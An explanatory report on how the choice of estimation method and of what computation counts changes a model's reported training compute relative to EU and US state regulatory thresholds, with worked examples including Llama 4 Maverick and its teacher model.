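# How the choice of estimation method changes a reported AI training compute figure

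## What a training compute figure measures and why its size matters

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. FLOP/s, by contrast, measures speed in operations per second. The European Union and several US states now attach legal duties to models whose training compute exceeds a fixed threshold, and they leave developers to work out the figure. Developers can use different methods, which do not always give the same answer.

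### From parameters to operations

A language model is, mechanically, a very long list of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts. The developer's software first cuts a large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass, the model processes these tokens and predicts each one from those before it. The software then compares the predictions with the actual tokens to measure the error. In the backward pass, it works back through the model to calculate how a small change in each parameter would change the error. After each batch of tokens, the software adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then starts on the next batch.

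Most of the arithmetic in both passes consists of multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the results. For example, a layer with 10 inputs and 10 outputs has 100 parameters, one for each connection between an input and an output. In the forward pass, the chip multiplies each parameter by its input and adds the product to a running sum. For one token, that takes 100 multiplications and 100 additions, or two operations per parameter. In the backward pass, the chip calculates how the error depends on each parameter, which takes 200 operations. It also calculates how the error depends on each of the layer's inputs, which takes another 200, and uses the result to do the same calculations for the layer before. The backward pass therefore takes about four operations per parameter, and the two passes together take about six.

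Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research group that tracks AI development, uses the same two-to-one ratio of backward-pass to forward-pass compute. The guide mostly leaves out the compute for updating the parameters, because developers update them once per large batch, not once per token.

If a model has N parameters and the developer trains it on D tokens, then

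training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

which people in the field call 6ND. It is a shortcut that leaves some operations out, and it assumes that every parameter is at work on every token. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, it gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

The factor of six depends on counting a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. Chips usually perform the pair as a single instruction, and some measuring tools count it as one operation. Epoch AI counts it as two because chip makers usually do so when they state the peak speed of their products. Counting the pair as one would halve the figure for the same model to 4.5 × 10^24, even if nothing else about the estimate changed.

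### Two families of methods

The calculation above is an example of the architecture-based method, which estimates training compute from the model's design and the amount of data it processed. The developer counts the operations in one forward pass, multiplies by three to include the backward pass, and then multiplies by the number of training examples and the number of times the model went through them. The developer can either assume two operations per parameter for the forward pass, which gives 6ND, or count the operations layer by layer. In both cases, the estimate doesn't depend on which chips were used or how long they ran.

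The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the peak speed of each chip and the utilisation. Suppose the developer trained the same 100-billion-parameter model on 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds). At full speed throughout, the chips would have carried out 2.6 × 10^25 operations. In practice, they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from each other. If the hardware FLOP utilisation was 40%, meaning that the chips achieved 40% of their peak speed counting every operation they carried out, the total is about 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP.

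The numbers are invented, but the situation is plausible. The two figures for the same training run differ by about 15% because the chips did some work that 6ND leaves out. The EU's main threshold, 10^25 FLOP, falls between them. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes both estimation methods.

### Why regulators count operations at all

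Regulators care about what a model can do, and training compute is at best a stand-in for that, but it has practical advantages. A developer has to settle the size of the model and the dataset before committing thousands of chips to a run, so a rough figure exists before training starts, long before release. Epoch AI listed this as an advantage in a 2025 post written jointly with a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, and added that the figure can be audited afterwards and compared across companies. The European Commission's simpler reason is that training compute combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples in one number, so one threshold can replace two.

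Training cost also rises with compute. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the 7.2 million chip-hours in the invented run above would cost about $14 million, and a run of 10^26 FLOP at the same rate would cost about $140 million. Legislators had this link in mind. California's SB 1047, which never became law, covered models above 10^26 operations only if training also cost more than $100 million at cloud prices, according to a California Assembly analysis. Its successor, SB 53, dropped the cost test for models, but supporters still presented the 10^26 threshold as a way to cover only well-resourced companies.

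Training compute is less closely linked to capability, and the link has been weakening. According to Epoch AI, when EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) made up 90 to 99% of a model's training compute, and more of it reliably gave a stronger model. Later stages have since come to improve models far more per operation. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which had extra training in step-by-step reasoning and more time to think when answering. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. Part of the gain came from the longer thinking, and it is a best guess that o1-high was built on GPT-4o. Even so, the extra training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, which is too small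 an increase to indicate such a large improvement.

The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy", and *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models behind the frontier may also come to pose catastrophic risk. Training compute is more defensible as a filter for choosing which models deserve a closer look. The filter's result depends on which side of the threshold a model falls, so the choice of estimation method matters for any model close to that threshold.

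### The thresholds in late 2026

The EU has two thresholds, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the consequences of each. Three US states share a third threshold. California's law is in force. Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026) reports that New York's governor signed the amended version of that state's law on 27 March 2026. Illinois became the third state to legislate in July, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Much of the detail on the states below comes from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), which compares all three laws. The last row is a proposal to governments from Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models.

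| Threshold | Where | Status in December 2026 | What follows from crossing it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP, if the model can generate language, or images or video from text | EU | Duties apply since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of training content | European Commission |
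| 10^25 FLOP | EU | As above | Notification within two weeks, model evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | European Commission |
| 10^26 operations | California | In force since 1 January 2026 | Transparency report before release, incident reports within 15 days; large developers also publish a safety framework; penalties up to $1 million | Latham & Watkins |
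| 10^26 operations | New York | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Much as in California, but incident reports within 72 hours, registration every two years, and up to $3 million for repeat violations | Latham & Watkins |
| 10^26 operations | Illinois | Takes effect in stages, January 2027 and January 2028 | Much as in New York, with yearly registration and a yearly independent audit of large developers | Latham & Watkins |
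| 10^25 FLOP, plus a revenue or spending test | Anthropic's proposal | Not law | Safety framework, risk reports every six months, system cards (published test results for a model), outside evaluation, incident reports within 15 days | Anthropic |

The legal effect of a compute figure depends on the jurisdiction. In the EU, neither of the two compute thresholds settles a model's classification on its own. The lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, is an indicative criterion. The European Commission chose it as the approximate compute needed to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data (about 17 trillion tokens by 6ND). A model above it that can only transcribe speech still falls outside the rules. Crossing the upper threshold, 10^25 FLOP, creates a presumption that the model poses systemic risk. The provider may contest that presumption, and the Commission may also designate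 a model that never reached the threshold. If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. The Commission's guidelines allow a margin of error in the compute estimate. They are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The three states include a threshold of 10^26 operations in their definition of a "frontier model", so a model at 9 × 10^25 operations is not one, however capable it is. The heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates. The definition also limits the Illinois audit as a check on compute figures. The auditor will have access to whatever is reasonably necessary to judge compliance, but a company that calculates that all its models fall below 10^26 operations is not a frontier developer and so has no duty to hire an auditor.

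The EU also has a relative threshold. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider, with the duties that entails, if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Whether a modification crosses this threshold depends on two estimates, which may come from different companies using different methods.

People disagree about where to set compute thresholds. On 30 November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a 10^25 FLOP cutoff would burden smaller firms (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). The article puts the leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times higher. Anthropic's published proposal partly addresses his objection by covering only developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year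 on AI research and development. This protects small firms only if the revenue or spending test stays in the text Congress considers. Congress was considering three serious frontier AI bills in early December, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) notes that none would override stronger state laws.

If the leading models are near 10^27, their developers have little to gain from a favourable method, because halving the figure would still leave them well above every threshold in the table. The method matters for models within about a factor of two of a threshold, such as a large company's mid-sized model, a newer company's biggest one, or a heavily modified version of another developer's model. There are many candidates around the EU threshold of 10^25. Rijo cites an Epoch AI count of 33 publicly disclosed models at or above it by June 2025, from 12 developers.

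### Error, lawful choice and false report

Rijo describes compute as "easy to count and hard to fake". It is doubtful that compute is easy to count, and a reviewer who believes it is may take every low figure for a mistake or a lie. For example, the developer of the hypothetical model discussed earlier might report 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold.

An incorrect figure may be an honest error. Perhaps the training records show 17 trillion tokens, but the person who filled in the form entered 15 trillion because they missed the last batch of data. The right 6ND figure is then 1.02 × 10^25, and the developer should correct the form and notify the Commission. If the developer knew about the 17 trillion and wrote 15 trillion anyway, the report is false, even though the number on the form is the same. A reviewer can find either problem by comparing the inputs of the calculation with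 the records, but to tell them apart the reviewer has to find out what the developer knew, and when.

In the third case, that comparison reveals no discrepancy. The model did process 15 trillion tokens, it does have 100 billion parameters, and the rule allows the architecture-based method. The developer knew that the hardware-based method would give 1.04 × 10^25 and lawfully chose to report the lower, architecture-based figure. Checking the inputs more carefully will not change the number, and there is nothing to correct or punish. Only a rule about the choice of method could change the outcome, so this case needs separate treatment from the other two.

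The line between a lawful choice of method and a false report is not always clear. Anthropic proposes to prohibit "intentionally false or materially misleading statements" in required disclosures. A developer might use the hardware-based method for all its earlier models, then switch to 6ND for the one model near the threshold without mentioning the change. Each figure would be correct for the method used, but a regulator could still argue that the omission was misleading. That argument would be much harder to make if the developer had named the method and given a reason for the change.

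## Reading the rule: permitted methods and error margins

The developer in the last example could lawfully report 9 × 10^24 FLOP because the European Commission lets the provider, the company that places the model on the EU market, choose the estimation method. The annex to the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI models sets out this choice in a few paragraphs.

### The annex on methods

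The European Commission lets providers "choose any method" if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30%. It allows either the hardware-based or the architecture-based method, "as appropriate to what is being estimated". It gives no other guidance on which to prefer. A provider could use one method for pre-training and the other for a later stage, or switch methods between models.

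Under the hardware-based method, a provider that changed the number of chips during training calculates the compute for each period separately and adds up the results. If it used several types of chip, it takes a weighted average of their peak speeds. The Commission does not define utilisation, which engineers measure in several ways that give different numbers.

For the architecture-based method, the Commission offers 6ND only as an approximation for "some dense large language models", where "dense" means that the model uses every parameter on every token. A footnote defines "large" as having far more parameters than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in the model's input context, the text it processes at once. For a context of a million tokens, one-twelfth is about 83,000, and today's language models have billions of parameters, so the condition excludes practically nothing. This is probably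 a drafting slip. In the 2020 paper that the Commission cites for the formula, Kaplan and colleagues compare the context with the width of the model's layers, which is usually in the thousands, so a model with a long context can easily fail that test.

The Commission's annex counts every operation the same, whatever the precision of its number format. A developer therefore can't lower its figure by counting an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, even though chips work faster in less precise formats. The wording mentions only floating-point precision, so a developer that trained partly with integer arithmetic could try to leave those operations out, but the argument would be weak because the same sentence covers "all operations".

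### Whether the July 2025 text still applies

The official download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) dates them 18 July 2025, and the Commission was still offering the same files there in August 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law-firm note of 30 July 2026, gives the date as 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another. If either were right, a revised annex might be in force, but there is no sign that the annex changed. The second date is probably a slip in the year, since the day and month are correct, and the note describes the same 10^23 criterion as the 2025 text. A reviewer should still check for a newer version before relying on the annex, because the Commission has reserved the right to amend or withdraw the guidelines.

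The AI Act sets the 10^25 threshold, but the Commission can change it through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the law. It has been considering this for more than a year. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans in September 2025. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms. LexisNexis (2026) summarises press coverage of an internal Commission note in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, and its headline lists a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities.

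*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although tens of models were expected to pass it within months. The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) mentions no change to it in its summary of the member states' AI Board meeting on 18 November. Raising the threshold would shift the problem to developers of larger models, who would have just as much choice of method.

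### What a 30% margin allows

Call the reported figure R and the true training compute T. The Commission sets the margin at 30% "of the reported estimate", so a report is within the margin if T lies between 0.7R and 1.3R. A reviewer usually wants to know the reverse, namely what a developer could report for a given T. Dividing by 1.3 and by 0.7 gives the answer:

T / 1.3 ≤ R ≤ T / 0.7, or about 0.77T ≤ R ≤ 1.43T

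The highest figure within the margin is therefore about 1.86 times the lowest.

| True training compute (FLOP) | Lowest figure within the margin | Highest figure within the margin | Can it appear below 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 × 10^24 | 6.9 × 10^24 | 1.29 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 1.0 × 10^25 | 7.7 × 10^24 | 1.43 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 1.29 × 10^25 | 9.92 × 10^24 | 1.84 × 10^25 | Yes, just |
| 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.15 × 10^25 | 2.14 × 10^25 | No |

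By this calculation, a model can be up to 30% over the threshold and still appear just under it. If the Commission had set the margin at 30% of the true figure, developers could have reported as little as 70% of it, and models trained with up to 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP could have appeared below the threshold. The actual wording allows less understatement and more overstatement than that. Developers rarely have a reason to overstate their own compute, but a company that modifies another developer's model may have a reason to overstate the compute used to train the original.

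The Commission calls this an "overall" margin, so it must cover all sources of error together. A developer whose token count and operation count are each 20% too low would report 0.64T, which is outside the margin even though either error alone would be within it.

### What "best judgement" requires

Suppose a developer has good records and is confident that the true total is 1.29 × 10^25 FLOP. Can it report 9.92 × 10^24?

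Read literally, the annex seems to let a provider report a figure other than the one it thinks most likely, as long as it judges the reported figure to be accurate within 30%. Grammatically, "best judgement" applies to whether the figure falls within that margin, and the Commission nowhere requires the provider to report its most likely estimate.

On the other reading, a provider has to report its central estimate, the figure it believes, and the margin covers only errors in that figure. This fits the Commission's stated reason for the margin, that precise figures can be hard to obtain, for instance before training is complete. It also fits the ordinary meaning of "estimate", since someone who measures a room at 12.9 metres and writes down 9.9 is not estimating its length.

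The second reading is better, mainly because of the notification duty in the AI Act. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will meet it. A developer that knows its model is at 1.29 × 10^25 knows it has met the threshold, even if the margin might let it report a lower figure. The guidelines cannot change the Act. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative, and the extra duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. The provider may also face a fine of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Relying on the literal reading would therefore be a large risk for a company with good records.

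Requiring a central estimate still does not settle which figure to report in the earlier example, where 6ND gave 9 × 10^24 and the hardware-based method gave 1.04 × 10^25. The developer may sincerely believe that the lower figure is the better estimate, and it may be right, since the annex does not require it to count some of the extra work the chips did. The Commission also does not require developers to try both methods, so the developer could skip the hardware-based calculation and have no second figure to explain.

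### What the provider has to write down

The Commission expects providers to document their assumptions, including the method and the uncertainties, and to estimate compute before the large pre-training run starts. If that estimate is below the threshold, the provider should monitor its actual and expected compute use throughout training and the rest of the model's life. A reviewer can therefore ask for at least the pre-run estimate and the monitoring data. If the method changed between them and the figure fell below 10^25 as a result, the reviewer should ask why.

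A provider that notifies the Commission must give its estimate to two significant figures and describe its approach, including how it filled gaps in the data. But only providers above the threshold have to notify. A developer that estimates 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP therefore doesn't have to describe its method, although a reviewer would most want a description when the estimate is this close to the threshold.

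The AI Act's general documentation duty partly fills this gap. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, on request. For training compute, the Act asks for the computational resources used, with the number of floating-point operations as an example, and the training time. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, has a Model Documentation Form with more specific fields. It asks for:

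- training time, in calendar days and in hardware days (one chip running for one day)
- the amount of computation used for training
- the method used to measure or estimate that amount

Together, these fields allow a rough check. The invented run from earlier took 300,000 hardware days, in which the chips could have carried out at most 2.6 × 10^25 operations. A reported figure of 9 × 10^24 implies that they ran at about 35% of their peak, which is plausible. If the developer had counted each multiplication and addition pair as one operation and reported 4.5 × 10^24, the implied share would be about 17%, low enough to justify a question.

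However, the documentation duty has an exception that depends on the compute figure. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, without charging for it and with its parameters public, do not have to keep this technical documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. An open model reported just above 10^25 normally needs the full documentation, while one reported just below may need none. A provider that reports a low figure may therefore not have to keep the records a reviewer would use to check it. The Commission still expects providers to document their estimates, but this expectation comes from non-binding guidelines.

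Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that the rules became enforceable in August 2026. Since then, the Commission has been able to request information from providers, but it is less certain whether it can check what they send. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society and other civil society groups. The groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use, among other things.

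The Commission could also reduce the checking needed by prescribing a method. The AI Act lets it adopt a delegated act on how to measure and calculate the resources reported in the technical documentation, to make that documentation comparable and verifiable. A technical standard could also set the method, but as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that its staff keep updated.

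### When a company modifies another company's model

In the cases so far, a low figure has helped the developer. But a company that modifies someone else's model can benefit from a high figure for the original, because the company normally becomes a provider when its modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute.

The limit is relative because the compute needed to train on a given amount of new data grows with the size of the model. Companies that modify large models would reach a fixed FLOP limit with much less data than companies that modify small ones. The test applies only to outside companies. If the original provider trains its own model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model.

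Suppose a company uses 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the invented 100-billion-parameter model. If the original model's training compute is estimated at 9 × 10^24, the limit is 3.0 × 10^24 and the company becomes a provider. If the estimate is 1.04 × 10^25, the limit is about 3.5 × 10^24 and the company does not become a provider. The original developer wants the lower estimate, to stay under 10^25, while the modifier wants the higher one, and each may be able to defend its method. A reviewer with both companies' calculations should compare their figures for the original model, since they describe the same training run.

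The 30% margin widens the range further. If the modifier reports its own compute at 0.77 times the true amount and the original's at 1.43 times the true amount, the reported ratio is 0.54 times the true ratio. A modification that used 61% of the original's compute could then appear to have used just under a third. This applies the literal reading twice, so the same objection holds. However, the modifier may know little about how the original was trained, and a high estimate of the original's compute is harder to disprove than a low estimate of the modifier's own.

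The Commission expects that some modifiers will not know the original model's training compute, and lets them estimate it using the same annex. If they cannot estimate it, the limit is fixed at a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original poses systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. These fallback limits can be much lower than the relative one. For an original that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and does not count as posing systemic risk, the relative limit is 3 × 10^24 FLOP and the fallback is about 3.3 × 10^22, roughly 90 times lower. A modifier therefore has a strong incentive to estimate the original's compute, and to make the estimate high.

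Claiming a high figure for the original carries some risk. If the original poses systemic risk and the modification crosses the limit, the Commission presumes that the modified model has the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the modifier takes on the heavier duties too. In 2025 the Commission expected few modifications to reach a third of the original's compute, and it describes the test as mainly "forward-looking".

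### The definition in California

California's SB 53 covers measurement much more briefly. Its threshold counts integer as well as floating-point operations, which closes the small gap in the EU wording, and includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications. The law does not name a method or an error margin, or require developers to record how they reached their figure.

The statute's lack of an error margin could hurt a careful developer. If the developer honestly estimated 9.5 × 10^25 and the true total was 1.05 × 10^26, its model was a frontier model despite the estimate. But the state would first have to establish the true total, and the statute does not specify how to count. A developer whose architecture-based figure is below 10^26 and whose hardware-based figure is above it could argue that it never crossed the threshold. In the EU, the same developer would have to defend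 its choice of method against the Commission's published expectations.

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The department must consider whether developers can apply the definition before training, how complex it is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Naming an estimation method and requiring developers to keep their calculations would both make verification easier. New York and Illinois share the threshold, so a change in California's definition could influence them too.

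### Why developers want latitude

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, has published its own principles for measuring training compute in an *Issue Brief*. Like the Commission, the Forum counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. It recommends choosing a method to suit the context and considers both hardware-based and architecture-based estimates valid, though it regards the architecture-based method as more precise and often preferable. A firm might start with a quick hardware-based estimate to see which of its models come near a threshold, then decide whether a more precise calculation is worth the effort.

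An estimate should be more precise when a model is close to the threshold, where the choice of method matters most. A rough figure is enough for a model at a tenth of the threshold, but a model at 95% needs the more precise method, even if a rough one gives a more convenient answer. The more precise, architecture-based figure will often also be lower than the hardware-based one, so a reviewer should not treat a switch to it near the threshold as evidence of bad faith. The reviewer can still ask for the earlier hardware-based estimate and an explanation of the difference.

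The Frontier Model Forum would also accept approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, such as leaving out the operations for adding biases (constants added to a layer's results) and for normalisation (rescaling values between layers). Leaving out operations can only lower the figure, so with a 5% limit a model could use at most about 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP and still be reported as under the EU threshold. The Commission's margin, read literally, extends to 1.3 × 10^25. The Forum's allowance is for operations that a developer knowingly leaves out, while the Commission's is for overall error. But the Forum's figure suggests that developers consider 5% enough for routine simplifications.

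Developers argue for more leeway than that on grounds of cost and uncertainty. Before a training run, nobody knows exactly how long it will last or how well the chips will perform. Compute is also hard to estimate for complex architectures. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses this difficulty but treats it as a reason for standardised methods.

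These arguments are strongest before training and weaken once the developer has logs of the finished run. The Commission describes training compute as "reasonably straightforward for providers to estimate", which is hard to reconcile with a 30% margin for a finished model. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, supports using compute as an imperfect measure for now, partly because providers will have to track it anyway to calculate their energy consumption. Companies that keep such records should be able to report a finished run's compute much more accurately than the Commission requires.

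## Deciding which computation belongs to the model

A developer with good records can work out how many operations its chips carried out, but it still has to decide which of them count towards the model. That decision can change the figure far more than the 30% margin does. The figure for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP if it covers only the model's own training, and at least 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 24 times as much, if it also includes the training of its teacher model.

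The boundary determines which computation counts. For the 10^25 threshold, the AI Act refers to "cumulative" compute. Its recitals, the explanatory text before the articles, give as examples pre-training, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation (using a model to produce training data). The European Commission generalizes this into a rule that providers should account for all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

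However, the Commission uses this wide definition only to assess whether a model poses systemic risk. Otherwise, training compute means only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. Generating synthetic data therefore counts towards the 10^25 threshold but not the 10^23 one, so a model can have two correct figures. A reviewer should ask which one the developer has reported.

### Four positions

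*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), proposes a test for doubtful cases. A computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates inputs specific to the model, which depend on the model's current state.

The second question is meant for cases like AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing one move during self-play took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training on that move took about 10^11. Leaving out self-play would therefore omit over 99% of the computation. The positions from self-play reflected how the system played at the time, so they would have been much less useful for training a different system.

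Erben and colleagues would also excuse developers from tracking minor items in detail if these make up less than 20% of the total. A model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could fall below the EU threshold as a result, although the regulator could still ask for any item that worried it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* leaves out the compute used for versions and branches that the developer discarded. It does not mention synthetic data or teacher models, whose outputs developers use to train other models. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) want to count all the compute that goes into a project, including data curation, teacher models and failed branches. They would exclude only open resources that others provide for free and work done solely to reduce risks to society.

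| Item | European Commission, final text | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | In | Out if reusable | Not addressed | In |
| Samples generated, then discarded | In, if the data is private | Out if reusable | Not addressed | In |
| Generating public synthetic data | Out | Out if reusable | Not addressed | Out if others released it |
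| Training a teacher | Out | Out if the teacher is frozen | Not addressed | In, unless others released it openly |
| Running a teacher | Not named, but probably in | In | Not addressed | In |
| Training a reward model | Out | Out if the reward model is frozen | Not addressed | In |
| Base checkpoint | In | In | Not addressed directly | In, unless others released it openly |
| Several sets of weights combined | All in | All in if merged, otherwise only the largest | All in, if trained further together | In, unless others released them openly |
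| Abandoned branches and experiments | Out if they yield only lessons | Out | Branches out | In |
| Work done only for safety | Testing out, training in | In if it updates parameters | Not addressed | Out |

Only the Commission's column has any official standing. California's SB 53 leaves most of these items open.

### Synthetic data and discarded samples

Generating a token takes one forward pass, or about two operations per parameter. Suppose that a 200-billion-parameter model generated 1 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens used to train the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model. Generating them would take 2 × 2 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 5% of the 9 × 10^24 FLOP that 6ND gives for training.

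But developers often generate several answers to the same prompt and keep only the best. If this developer kept one token in ten, generation took 4 × 10^24 FLOP and the total rises to 1.3 × 10^25, over the EU threshold. The European Commission counts the discarded samples. In its example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the top 10, and all 100 count because the developer needed them to find those 10.

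It makes no difference whether the developer generated private data itself or bought it. A buyer may not know how large the generator was or how many samples the seller discarded. The European Commission's April 2025 draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, allowed reasonable estimates in such cases if the provider documented its method. The final text drops that passage and relies on the 30% margin and the general documentation rules. The easiest way to lower the figure is to assume that the seller kept nearly every sample, so a reviewer should look for that assumption and ask what supports it.

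Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data that other developers could reuse. They compare such data to human-written text, which a developer can also store and use for many models. An auditor can't easily tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text, let alone which model wrote it. The compute behind each sample also depends on how strictly the samples were filtered. They cite UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated answers built with 17 models, many of them closed models whose compute use is undisclosed.

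These problems are serious for an outsider but much less serious for a developer that generated the data itself and has the logs. The recital is a bigger obstacle to their proposal, as they acknowledge, because it lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. Their exclusion does not cover samples that depend on the model's current state, as in some reinforcement learning.

Developers also use models to read existing data and decide what to keep, which takes two operations per parameter for each token read. According to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, Meta had Llama models judge training examples for Llama 4 and removed the half that were easiest to predict. Erben and colleagues leave out data preprocessing, while Casper and colleagues count data curation. The Commission doesn't mention filtering, but the general rule suggests that it counts because it is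 meant to improve the model.

### Teachers and reward models

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. The student may learn from text that the teacher generated, or from soft labels, which are the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token. The developer uses computation to train the teacher, run it on the data, and train the student, and everyone counts the student's training.

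The European Commission explicitly excludes the compute used to train a teacher, which it calls a "parent model". Its April 2025 draft did not mention teachers. The draft counted activities that fed directly into training but excluded those that came before the large pre-training run, so a developer and a regulator could each have cited it to support opposite positions on whether a teacher's compute counts.

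Not everyone reads the final text as excluding a teacher's training. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm article, treats distilled and quantised versions as including the original model's training compute. That makes sense for quantised models, which have the same weights in a less precise number format. For distilled models, it is hard to reconcile with the exclusion unless the student started from a copy of some of the teacher's weights. The Commission counts the training behind inherited weights, so a reviewer should ask how the developer initialised the student's weights.

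The Commission doesn't say whether running the teacher counts. It probably does, because the exclusion covers only compute used to train the teacher, and the Commission counts forward passes that generate private synthetic data. Erben and colleagues count the forward passes of a frozen teacher, one that does not change while the student trains, but not the compute used to train it. They count both models' compute in full if the two train each other.

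Erben and colleagues' own criteria don't support this very well. A frozen teacher's soft labels don't depend on the student's current state, and a developer could store them and reuse them for another student. Under those criteria, the labels are a reusable dataset, which Erben and colleagues would leave out. They do list distillation among the problems that still need work.

The same questions apply to reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The Commission leaves out the compute used to train them and doesn't mention the compute used to run them. The amounts can be tiny. Erben and colleagues calculate that preference training for Tülu 405B, in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, including the forward passes of a frozen reference model. Training the original model took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 80,000 times as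 much. Because the amounts can be this small, a reviewer with limited time should look at teacher models first.

### Llama 4 Maverick and its teacher

Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters, called active parameters, on each token. In *Llama 4*, Lockwood quotes Meta's figures of 400 billion total parameters and 17 billion active ones. Meta trained Maverick on 22 trillion tokens, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. Its teacher, Behemoth, had 288 billion active parameters and was still in training when Meta released Maverick, as *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) reports. Lockwood puts Behemoth's training data at over 30 trillion tokens and adds that Meta abandoned the model before release.

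With active parameters as N, 6ND gives:

- Maverick: 6 × 1.7 × 10^10 × 2.2 × 10^13 ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP
- Behemoth: 6 × 2.88 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^13 ≈ 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Maverick's training compute alone is above the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 and well below its higher threshold of 10^25. Behemoth's is about five times 10^25 but below the 10^26 threshold in the US states. Adding the two gives 5.4 × 10^25, which is also between 10^25 and 10^26.

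A forward pass through Behemoth, the teacher model, takes 2 × 2.88 × 10^11 operations per token, so running it on all 22 trillion of Maverick's tokens would take about 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than five times the compute of Maverick's own training, and it exceeds the EU threshold by itself.

Meta avoided much of this computation by using "codistillation", in which the student learned from the results of forward passes that Behemoth was already running for its own training. Capacity Media's *Meet Meta's Llama 4* quotes Meta as saying that this covered the majority of the student's training data, and that Meta ran extra forward passes for new data. If "majority" means more than half of the tokens, the extra passes covered fewer than 11 trillion tokens and took less than 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

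| What counts for Maverick | FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training | 2.2 × 10^24 | No |
| Its own training and the extra teacher passes | Less than 8.6 × 10^24 | No |
| Its own training and teacher passes on all its data | 1.5 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Its own training and the teacher's training | At least 5.4 × 10^25 | Yes |

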